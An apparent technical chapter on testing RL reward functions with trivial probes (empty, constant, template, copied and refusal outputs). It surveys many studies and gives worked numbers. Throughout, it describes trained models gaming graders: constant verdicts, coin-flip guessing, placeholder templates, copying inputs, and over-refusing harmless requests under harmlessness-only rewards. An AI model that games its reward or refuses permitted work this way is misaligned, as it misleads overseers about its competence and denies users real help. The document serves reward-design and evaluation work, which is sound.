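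| Attempt | Timeouts score 0 | Code drops timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Timed out | −0.38 | no update |

If the code drops timeouts, training penalizes wrong answers but not timeouts. As it makes wrong answers less likely, it can make timeouts more likely. Developers may have a good reason to drop a timeout, such as a server failure that the model didn't cause. They need to record the cause of each timeout and give a score of 0 to those the model caused.

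### Tests that must fail before the repair

The empty probe is already routine for code-repair tasks, under another name. An empty output is an empty patch, so scoring it means running the tests on the unrepaired program. The tests usually fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests must fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterwards, which confirms that an empty patch fails and a correct one succeeds. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both times, so they catch patches that break something else.

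*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi on two of its models, applies this rule to its training tasks that have a reference patch. It also removes tasks whose test results on the same code change over eight reruns.

Eight reruns catch very unreliable tests but miss many mildly unreliable ones. If a fail-to-pass test passes by chance 30% of the time on the unrepaired program, the probability that it passes at least once in eight runs, and so is caught, is 94%. If it passes by chance 5% of the time, it fails all eight runs with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and the task stays in the training set. MiMo-V2.6 makes 16 attempts at each task. If none of them repairs the bug, the probability that at least one passes the 5% test anyway is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

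Developers of other kinds of training task have adopted similar rules. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, writes its rule as two equations:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

R is the task's grader, E₀ is the starting state and E* is a state in which the task is complete.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a weaker version of this check. Each generated task has a series of score thresholds, from basic to demanding, and a dummy submission must score worse than the most demanding one. If the thresholds are accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and the dummy scores 0.7, the task passes the check even though the dummy clears the first threshold. If training gives partial credit for each threshold, the dummy earns some of that credit. Requiring the dummy to score worse than the lowest threshold would prevent this.

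### When doing nothing is right

As a side effect, UI-Mate's rule removes every task where the right response is to change nothing, because the starting and completed states are the same and no grader can give one state both 0 and 1. A model trained only on the remaining tasks is never rewarded for leaving things alone, which is a serious gap in an agent that can issue refunds.

Such tasks are therefore worth keeping, even though an idle agent passes them without understanding the request and leaves the customer without an answer.

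One remedy is to pair each of these tasks with a similar one that needs action. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does this for the retail part of τ²-bench. It has 96 blocked tasks, each with a feasible counterpart that keeps the original request and database. The blocked tasks come in three groups of 32:

- Infeasible tasks lack something the request depends on, or ask for an operation that the system doesn't support.
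- Ambiguous tasks demand final states that cannot both hold.
- Traps contain an obstacle that the agent can discover only by looking something up.

The evaluation also counts false abstentions, in which the agent declines a task it could have done.

An agent that always stays idle can get at most one task in each pair right, so it scores zero on a benchmark that gives credit only for getting both right. Joint credit is awkward in GRPO because the algorithm compares attempts at a single task. If each task is rewarded separately, an idle attempt can still earn full marks on the blocked task. Pairing helps because idling fails the feasible task, but only if the model sometimes solves that task. Pairing also doubles the number of tasks to run, and someone has to confirm that each blocked task really is blocked. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, all 96 went through execution checks and independent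 review.

Another remedy is to require the agent to give a reason for refusing a request. If it has to choose from four equally common reasons, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and the floor on τ-bench's airline tasks would fall from 38% to 9.5%. Free text is harder to guess but also harder to grade. A string match on "non-refundable" rejects an agent that correctly tells the customer the fare can't be refunded. An LLM judge can accept the paraphrase, but it makes errors and costs money on every attempt. A stock refusal that mentions the right rule may satisfy either grader.

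The grader can also require evidence that the agent looked, such as a call that retrieves the booking. However, it will then reject an agent that got the same information from a different call. A model can also learn to make the required call and ignore the result. Pairing guards against ignoring the result if the two tasks use the same request and differ only in what the look-up returns, because an agent that ignores the result cannot tell the tasks apart.

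## Constant answers and fixed templates

A constant answer earns credit whenever it is right, so the baseline score it sets depends on how often each outcome occurs. If 93 of 100 test cases have the same correct result, a program that always reports that result scores 0.93 without examining any of them.

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1, a model that works as a team of agents, on 147 environments. In 16 of them, they had to remove a minimum score that agents could get by always giving the same verdict or by echoing the input. In one environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, which compiles shaders (small programs that run on a graphics chip). The expected result in 93% of the visible compilation tests was for the driver to reject the shader. The three highest-scoring drivers got between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from a compile function that always reported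 failure. That function alone scored about 0.6, while the best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37.

In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format used in browsers. Printing "error" for every module scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score.

A large cluster of sessions at one exact score usually means that they gave a constant answer, and Zarov and colleagues looked for such clusters throughout training. The graphics drivers would have been harder to spot this way because the agents had added other work to the constant, so their scores differed. The team also read the code of the best sessions in each environment, which can catch such cases. But running a one-line stub before training would have revealed both score floors.

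A constant answer can also score highly on tasks with numerical answers if the scale's zero point is too low. Zarov and colleagues found regression tasks where always predicting the mean scored highly for this reason. Suppose house prices average $300,000 with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the score is 1 minus the model's typical error divided by the error of predicting zero. Predicting zero has a typical error of about $304,000, so always answering $300,000 scores 0.84. A model that cuts the error to $40,000 scores only 0.87. If the score instead divides by the error of predicting the mean, the two scores become 0 and 0.20.

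Trivial outputs usually score lower when a reward function requires several things at once. In Bathla's customer support environment, an agent solves a task only if it takes the right actions, gives the right reason code and replies in the customer's language. An agent that always gives the most common answer solves 13% of the 76 tasks. One that takes all the right actions but always replies in English solves none.

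### A coin flip that beats honest work

One of Avalon-M1's environments tested whether cryptographic code accepted inputs labelled valid and rejected inputs labelled invalid. For each group of inputs, the grader multiplied the pass rate on the valid ones by the pass rate on the invalid ones, so constant answers scored 0. Code that accepts everything gets 1 × 0, and code that rejects everything gets 0 × 1.

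Code that flips a coin for each input, however, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and estimated its total score at about 12,200, eight times the 1,500 that a partial reference implementation earned. An honest implementation that accepts every valid input but catches only 20% of the invalid ones scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, less than the coin flip.

A coin flip scores 0 on Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. If a guesser accepts each input with probability p, its false positive rate is p and its false negative rate is 1 − p, so J = 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0 for any p. Always accepting (p = 1) and always rejecting (p = 0) therefore also score 0. An implementation that accepts every valid input and catches 20% of the invalid ones scores 0.2.

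The always-accept and always-reject probes both score zero under the product rule, so a designer who ran only those two would have missed this flaw. The probes should also include a random guesser, with its score averaged over several seeds.

### Removing the floor

Zarov and colleagues used several corrections, and they are not equally strong. Take 100 shaders, of which 93 are broken and 7 work. Suppose an honest but unfinished compiler accepts all 7 working shaders and rejects 40% of the broken ones:

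| Scoring rule | Always reject | Coin flip | Unfinished compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases right | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Average of the two pass rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Product of the two pass rates | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Credit for rejections scaled by the pass rate on working shaders | 0 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Averaging the pass rates puts the honest compiler ahead but leaves a floor of 0.5, which the designer can remove by rescaling. Under the fourth rule, easy cases earn credit only in proportion to success on the hard ones. This works best when nobody can pass the hard cases by guessing, for example because the driver has to draw a correct image.

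A coin flip can earn a positive average score on small groups if the grader raises negative values of J to zero. Without that change, its positive and negative scores cancel out. With one valid and one invalid input, a coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1) and one right otherwise (J = 0), so raising the negative scores to zero increases the average from 0 to 0.25. With ten inputs of each kind, the average would be about 0.09. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the negative scores, or reduce it by calculating J over larger groups.

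Zarov and colleagues also added automated tests asserting that every stub scores approximately zero. Their stubs always pass, always fail, return nothing or give a constant answer. Unlike a single check before training, these tests can run again whenever someone edits the grader, and this team merged 305 fixes during one training run.

Testing a stub that is constant throughout can't show whether a model could keep just one part of its behaviour constant and still be rewarded. *LegoEnv* (2026) automatically builds tool-use environments that pass both the reference-solution and do-nothing controls. But every request in them requires at least one change to stored data, which leaves the same gap as UI-Mate's rule. After supervised training on this data, two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether a model can tell when a request is irrelevant to its tools.

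### Questions that a model can guess

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for tasks whose answers vary but can still be guessed. The team excludes multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For each remaining question, they have a model guess the answer eight times without any reasoning steps, and they remove the question if any guess is correct. They worry that the grader will accept a correct answer that came from bad reasoning, so that training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

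If each guess is independently right with probability g, a question survives the filter with probability (1 − g)^8:

| Chance that one guess is right | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |

The filter removes most questions that are easy to guess but leaves many that the model can guess only occasionally. It also removes questions that the model can answer properly without writing out steps. Losing these is probably acceptable in a large dataset, since the model would learn little reasoning from them.

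The result of such a test depends as much on the form of the answer as on the difficulty of the problem. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. A puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers, so eight random guesses would include the right one about 66% of the time. With seven characters there are 128 possible answers, and the chance falls to 6%. Xie and colleagues saw the model guess repeatedly without proper reasoning, among other habits, during training.

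A model can still reason its way to a guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes guess-and-verify, in which a model tries candidate answers until one fits the conditions of the problem, without deriving it. When only the final answer is rewarded, guess-and-verify is always a better strategy than giving up. The paper conjectures that such training encourages the habit but does not test this. Kimi's filter would often miss questions that can be solved this way, because checking candidates takes reasoning steps that the filter does not allow.

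### One sentence for every translation

BLEURT is a neural metric that scores the quality of a machine translation by comparing it with a reference. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned an English-to-German translation model to raise that score. The model began to translate unrelated sentences as versions of a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. The two most common versions made up 1,075 of the 3,003 outputs on the test set.

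BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while the BLEU score fell to zero. A German-to-English model trained with another neural metric, BARTScore, learned to repeat "Mallorca!"

Yan and colleagues attribute the BLEURT failure partly to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The translation model could easily produce such sentences, and BLEURT had learned from related data. A constant probe such as "0" might well have scored badly and missed the problem. Now that the review is known, testing this version of BLEURT by scoring the review against a handful of unrelated references takes a minute.

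Training on the average of BLEURT and a second metric stopped the collapse into repeated sentences. This worked with both BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, and COMET, another learned metric. Neither shared BLEURT's flaw, but Yan and colleagues warn that their method cannot find flaws common to all the metrics they compared.

By 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules instead of learned scores for its reasoning rewards. Rules are much easier to inspect, but some of them also give a high reward to the same answer on every prompt.

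### Templates that earn the format reward

Many reasoning models earn part of their reward for putting their reasoning and answer inside the right tags. When Xie and colleagues used an early version of such a reward, their model sometimes repeated the question or wrote phrases such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. Their system prompt had illustrated the format with the words "reasoning process here". Running the reward function on this unchanged example would have tested for the problem before training.

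They tightened the rule so that each tag must appear exactly once and in order, and also required genuine reasoning. A regular expression can check the tags but not whether the reasoning is genuine. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) instead withholds the format reward if the reasoning is shorter than 100 characters. This stops a model from skipping straight to the answer, but 100 characters of filler would pass.

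The total score for a filled-in template depends on the rest of the reward. Xie and colleagues give 1 point for a correct format, then add 2 for a correct answer or subtract 1.5 for a readable wrong answer and 2 for a missing one. A filled-in template therefore scores −0.5 with a wrong guess and −1 with no answer, so guessing always scores higher than leaving the answer out.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the format only 0.1, against 1 for correctness. In GRPO, the effect of this smaller weight depends on whether any attempt in the group is correct. Consider eight attempts, four of them without the right format:

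| Group | Attempt | Advantage if format is worth 1 | Advantage if format is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | Correct and formatted | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| | Wrong but formatted (three) | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| | Unformatted (four) | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| None correct | Wrong but formatted (four) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Unformatted (four) | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When the format reward is reduced to 0.1 and one attempt is correct, training discourages wrong answers that only follow the template. If no attempt is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction, and training reinforces the template as strongly as before. Reducing the reward therefore has no effect on tasks the model can't yet solve, unless the algorithm skips that division.

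A format reward stops influencing training once every attempt has the right format, so it is fairly safe if the model learns the tags and keeps reasoning inside them. The risk is that the model first learns to put filler inside the tags.

### Instructions that a template can satisfy

Format checks are a bigger problem when they are the whole reward. To train a model to follow instructions precisely, developers add a checkable constraint to a request, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword, and reward any reply that satisfies it. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced RLVR, took half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts from such tasks.

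One prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs separated by a row of asterisks. The trained model replied "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to 5. This run used a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and the report presents it as not over-optimised. With a penalty one tenth as large, the replies had no meaningful content.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, give a similar example. Asked for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, a model can reply "<<title>>" and pass a check that looks only for the brackets. They list four common patterns:

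- copied placeholders, such as "[name]"
- lists of dummy entries
- a letter or word repeated to reach a required count
- section markers with nothing between them

Guo and colleagues use these patterns as trip wires. They give the model special instructions that invite such shortcuts and count how often it takes one, but they keep the result out of the reward so that training cannot teach the model to evade the test. Adding an LLM judge that checks whether a reply fulfils the request's purpose reduced the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The same patterns would work equally well before training as template probes for the constraint checkers.

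The problem persists with better models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied IFBench, a benchmark from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that tests models on constraints they have not seen before. When a request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. LLM judges rated this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

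Yoon and colleagues then trained five model configurations with GRPO on 95,373 prompts, rewarding only constraint satisfaction. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but quality fell in all five configurations, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Their alternative reward largely avoided this loss, though some might be inevitable because an awkward constraint can make any answer worse.

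That reward, called CALIF, uses the original model to estimate whether a reply reads like an answer to the request. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to a reply when it sees the request without the constraint. Before training, the researchers calculate ℓ₀ for the original model's reply to the constrained request and ℓ₁ for its reply to the plain request. If v is the share of constraints satisfied and ℓ₀ is no greater than ℓ₁, the reward is:

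- v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The upper limit is needed because rewarding high probability without one produced repeated phrases, which are very predictable. With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64 and quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting value, but this meant losing more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

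A template probe would barely show this improvement. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an unlikely answer to most requests, so its ℓ would probably fall below ℓ₀, and it would still receive a reward of 1, compared with 1.1 for a proper reply. But in a group where all eight attempts satisfy the constraint, four with a template and four with a real answer, GRPO turns that difference into advantages of −1 and +1. In a group where most attempts break the constraint, the template still scores well above them.

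## Copying the input

A good correction of a 20-word sentence with one wrong word usually leaves the other 19 unchanged. If the reward is the share of words that match a reference correction, returning the original sentence scores 0.95. An attempt that fixes the mistake but also makes acceptable changes to two other words scores 0.90.

The copying probe submits the task's own text as the output. Under a similarity measure, this scores well wherever good outputs resemble their inputs. A simplified sentence keeps most of the original's words, a summary reuses the article's names and facts, and a polite email has the same content as the rude version. A Norwegian sentence shares many words with its Danish translation. In code editing, the repaired file may differ from the broken one by a single line, so a grader that compares files would give the broken one nearly full marks. Grading with tests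 that fail on the unmodified repository avoids this problem.

### A product submitted as its own reactants

In retrosynthesis, a chemist starts from a product and works out which molecules, called reactants, would combine to make it. Software often compares molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of structural features. It divides the number of features that two fingerprints share by the number that appear in either.

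In an invented example, a product has 40 features, its true reactants have 50, and 36 are in both. Submitting the product as the answer scores 36 / (40 + 50 − 36) = 36/54, or 0.67. A real but incorrect attempt with 45 features, 30 of them shared with the true reactants, scores 30 / (45 + 50 − 30) = 30/65, or 0.46.

Zarov and colleagues found this fault in one of Avalon-M1's environments. The grader compared the fingerprints of the proposed and true reactants. Submitting the product as its own reactant scored 0.67, while genuine but incorrect attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

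Such a fault can affect training even if the model sometimes finds the right answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer that isn't a copy scores 0.48, and one of eight attempts copies the product. If two attempts are correct, the group's average is 0.63. The copy still scores above that, so GRPO makes copying more likely. The copy falls below average only when at least three attempts are correct.

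Rejecting any answer identical to the product would stop exact copies, but a copy with one atom changed might score about the same. Scoring only the features that should change is safer. In the invented example, 14 features appear only in the reactants and 4 only in the product, and a copy of the product gets all 18 wrong.

### What unedited sentences score

Text-rewriting researchers have known for years that copying the input can score well. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) compared systems that turn negative Yelp reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The unedited reviews scored 31.4 BLEU against 1,000 human rewrites, while the best system scored 22.5. A classifier assigned the target sentiment to only 2.4% of the unedited reviews, compared with 84.3% of that system's outputs.

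Adding a style score to the reward helps, but the result depends on how the designer combines it with the content score. In *Style Transformer* (2019), copied Yelp reviews score 100 for content preservation, measured as BLEU against the input, and 3.8 for style. The ordinary average of these scores is 51.9, which is high for unchanged text, while the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 19.5. One trained system in the same comparison scores 44.1 for content and 84.3 for style, which gives an ordinary average of 64.2 and a geometric mean of 61.0. Pang proposes subtracting a threshold from each score, setting negative results to zero, and then multiplying. With a style threshold above 3.8, the copied reviews would get a total of zero.

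Copying the input can also earn a high BLEU score in text simplification. *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (2023) reports a BLEU score of 88.77 for unedited sentences and 76.36 for truncated ones. In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) found that BLEU often correlates negatively with simplicity.

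*A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification* (2017) uses a variant called iBLEU, which subtracts the output's overlap with the input:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, input)

The weight α can determine whether a copy scores higher than a good rewrite. Suppose a copy has a BLEU of 0.89 against the reference and 1 against the input, while a good rewrite has 0.75 and 0.70. With α at 0.9, the copy scores 0.70 and the rewrite 0.61. The rewrite scores higher only if α is below about 0.68.

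### How SARI scores a copy

SARI, now the usual metric for simplification, scores the changes instead. It uses the references to sort words into those the system should have kept, deleted and added, then calculates an F1 score for each group and averages the three. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's choices that were right, with recall, the share of the right choices that it made. SARI also does this for runs of two to four words, but the example here uses only single words. Suppose the source is "The physician administered treatment yesterday" and the reference is "The doctor gave treatment".

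| Output | Keep | Delete | Add | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, unchanged | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| The physician administered treatment | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.39 |
| The doctor administered treatment yesterday | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| The reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SARI gives the copy credit only for the words it was right to keep. Cutting the last word doubles the score, although the remaining words are no simpler. SARI would also give credit for deleting "physician" without replacing it. *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) warns that rewarding deletion can give ungrammatical or irrelevant outputs a good score, so it discards versions of its model whose BLEU falls too low.

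*MUSS* (2020) measured both floors on three English datasets. The truncated version keeps the first 80% of the words, and the human score comes from comparing each reference with the others:

| Output | ASSET | TurkCorpus | Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited source | 20.73 | 26.29 | 12.24 |
| Truncated source | 29.85 | 33.10 | 25.49 |
| Human simplification | 44.87 | 40.04 | – |

On TurkCorpus, truncated copies of the input matched the SARI score of one of the trained systems, which got 33.09. On a French dataset, truncated copies got 33.44, against 33.48 for a pipeline that translated the text into English, simplified it and translated it back. A designer who uses SARI as a reward should therefore test truncated copies as well as full ones.

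### Summarisers that learned to copy

Human raters can also prefer copies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They trained a reward model to predict which of several summaries raters would choose as the best, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. After 60,000 human labels, the language model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

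Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But lead-3, a script that copies the first three sentences, beat the human-written summaries on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and it beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

There is a fair case that the model was doing what the raters wanted. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of the trained model's accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The trained model also chose its sentences with some care. It began 77.6% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a preamble.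 (The original model skipped preambles too, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a taste for copying.)

The raters' preference for lead-3 over human summaries suggests that they were not judging what the researchers had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it is quick. The researchers had trouble monitoring the quality of the ratings during training and didn't catch this in time.

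Reward hacking seems too strong a term for what the model did, because a copied summary is still a summary. The weakness was in the ratings, and testing lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of an article, could have exposed it before training. If raters prefer those sentences to a person's summary, the designer should find out why before buying 60,000 labels. Switching to ROUGE would not have solved the problem, because lead-3's average ROUGE score on news was 31.55 and the best model in the experiment scored 31.60.

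### Faithful answers made of copied sentences

Copying can also raise a reward when the grader makes no mistakes at all. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, which depends on how many of them the model copied:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

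Here ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares that the passages support among copied sentences and sentences in the model's own words, respectively. In one human-labelled set of answers, the passages did not support 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. With those rates, R rises from 0.878 to 0.981 as ρ goes from 0 to 1, even when every verdict is correct.

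When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, using an automatic checker, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. The share of text that was copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, a separate measure of correctness, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Before training, a probe that returned the first sentence of the first passage for every question would probably have scored close to 100%.

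Penalising copying reduced the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The researchers' own method credits a sentence only if it is mostly in the model's own words, says more than the question, and is supported by the passages. It also compares each sentence with all the others in the group, so a copied sentence in a good answer does not benefit from its neighbours. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of sentences in the model's own words fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. However, a quotation earns nothing, even where the exact wording matters, as it can in law.

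### Penalties and baselines for the copy

In search, the unedited query can be hard to beat. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite queries so that a search system would rank relevant documents higher. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 out of 1. Six of the nine untrained models they tested made the queries worse, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Unsurprisingly, when the team reproduced earlier training methods, the resulting models tended to return the query unchanged.

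The team's first prompt told the model to keep a query if it could not improve it, and the trained model changed 50.9% of queries and scored 0.671. With a prompt that encouraged rewriting, it changed 95.1% and scored 0.694. Adding a small penalty for returning the exact query raised the share of changed queries to 99.8%, but the score fell to 0.692. The drop is slight, but it fits the team's explanation that some queries were already as good as they could be. An exact-match penalty is also easy to evade, since adding a full stop may be enough. Running the copying probe with one trivial change would test whether the reward function has this weakness.

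Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, penalize copying except when the text needs no editing. Their reward is SARI on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by a length penalty. They subtract 0.5 if the output equals the source, unless the reference does too, and set any negative reward to zero. An unedited sentence with MUSS's average score of about 0.21 would therefore receive a reward of zero, while a truncated one would keep its 0.30. The exception probably had little effect in this experiment because the researchers had already removed near-identical pairs from the training data.

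Another approach measures improvement over the copy. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a model to reword text before a fixed system translates it. The system translates both versions, and the reward is the gain in translation quality from the rewording. Returning the original earns zero, and a rewrite that worsens the translation earns less than zero. Subtracting the same floor from every attempt at a task doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but here a negative average reward means that the model would do better to leave the text alone.

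The input can also contain working code. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write faster versions of programs for graphics chips. Each task supplied a slow but correct implementation in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In early experiments with a small model, many answers copied or called that implementation. When the model could not write a correct program itself, these were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforced them heavily. The developers switched to a stronger model, which rewrote the simple operations but left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Submitting the supplied implementation before training would have revealed that copying it earned a reward. Finding the partial copying problem requires a test answer that changes one easy line and copies the rest.

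### Comparing the copy with a good rewrite

A high score for the copy does not show by itself that the grader is wrong, because some inputs need only a light edit or none. The designer has to compare the copy with a good rewrite of the same input. In an invented example, 40 of 100 sentences are already simple and the other 60 need work:

| Grader | Copy, 40 simple sentences | Copy, 60 others | Good rewrite, 60 others | Copy's overall average |
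|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An unchanged copy of the input has the same minimum score under both graders. Grader A scores the copy higher than a good rewrite only when the sentence doesn't need rewriting. Grader B scores it higher on all 60 sentences that do need rewriting, so training on grader B would teach the model to leave difficult sentences unchanged.

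If the grader measures similarity to a reference solution, that reference is a poor choice for the good rewrite because it gets full marks by definition. A second person's rewrite gives a fairer comparison. Datasets with several references per input already include such rewrites, and the designer can score each reference against the others, as *MUSS* did. With only one reference, a good rewrite can score lower than the copied input just because its wording differs from the reference.

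When an unchanged copy of the input scores well, someone has to read the input and decide whether it needed changing. If it did, the designer should repair the grader or drop the task. If it didn't, the task is worth keeping, like the airline requests on which an agent should change nothing.

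## Refusals and abstentions

The refusal probe, which politely declines every task, scores zero on most mathematics and coding tasks because a refusal contains no answer. But it can score very well when the reward only penalizes faults in an output, because a refusal contains almost nothing that could be harmful or false.

### Harmlessness scored alone

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many of the assistants they trained gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

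*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that answering "I can't answer that" to prompts written to provoke harm is probably enough for a very good score, and a model only has to recognise such prompts to do this. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but gave little idea of what a good reply would be. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), adds that one objectionable question could leave the assistant evasive for the rest of the conversation.

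The same team trained preference models on harmlessness comparisons alone. These models did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful of two replies, so a reward built this way tends to favour the less helpful reply.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used GRPO with a safety reward that trivial answers could maximise. A moderation model scores each answer for several kinds of harm, and the reward is 1 if the highest score, h, is below 0.1 and 1 − h otherwise. If a prompt asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, "I'm sorry", a blank answer or "Cocktails are sweet" could therefore receive a reward of 1. When they trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off, the replies became much shorter and the model refused harmless requests too.

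They fixed this by adding harmless prompts, including some that merely sound harmful, and using a separate reward model to score the responses to those prompts for helpfulness. However, as they raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the model became safer but refused more.

Pairing harmful and harmless prompts is now common, but it doesn't remove the tension between refusing one and complying with the other. The judge in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores replies to both, but reinforcement learning still improved the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% while reducing its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5% (both relative changes). A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance and reversed part of the improvement in refusals.

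The choice of harmless prompts probably also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) built harmless training requests around cues taken from the harmful ones. In supervised fine-tuning, these requests led to far fewer unnecessary refusals than a general set of instructions did.

A refusal probe's overall average is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of prompts. If a refusal earns 1 on harmful prompts and 0.1 on harmless ones, it averages 0.55 on an even split and 0.91 when 90% of the prompts are harmful. The designer should calculate separate averages for harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. A refusal can earn full marks on the harmful prompts, but on the others it should score below even a mediocre answer.

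### Truthfulness without informativeness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. For this reason, it also scores whether an answer is informative.

The best model tested in TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. Answering "No comment" to every question would score 100% and 0%, so a reward for truthfulness alone would rank it above the human.

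Less obvious evasions also score well. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest falsely predicted seven years of bad luck.

Giving credit only to answers that are both true and informative reduces the refusal probe's score to zero. But a false answer also earns zero, so guessing never scores lower than refusing.

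### Graders that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing over abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 on average.

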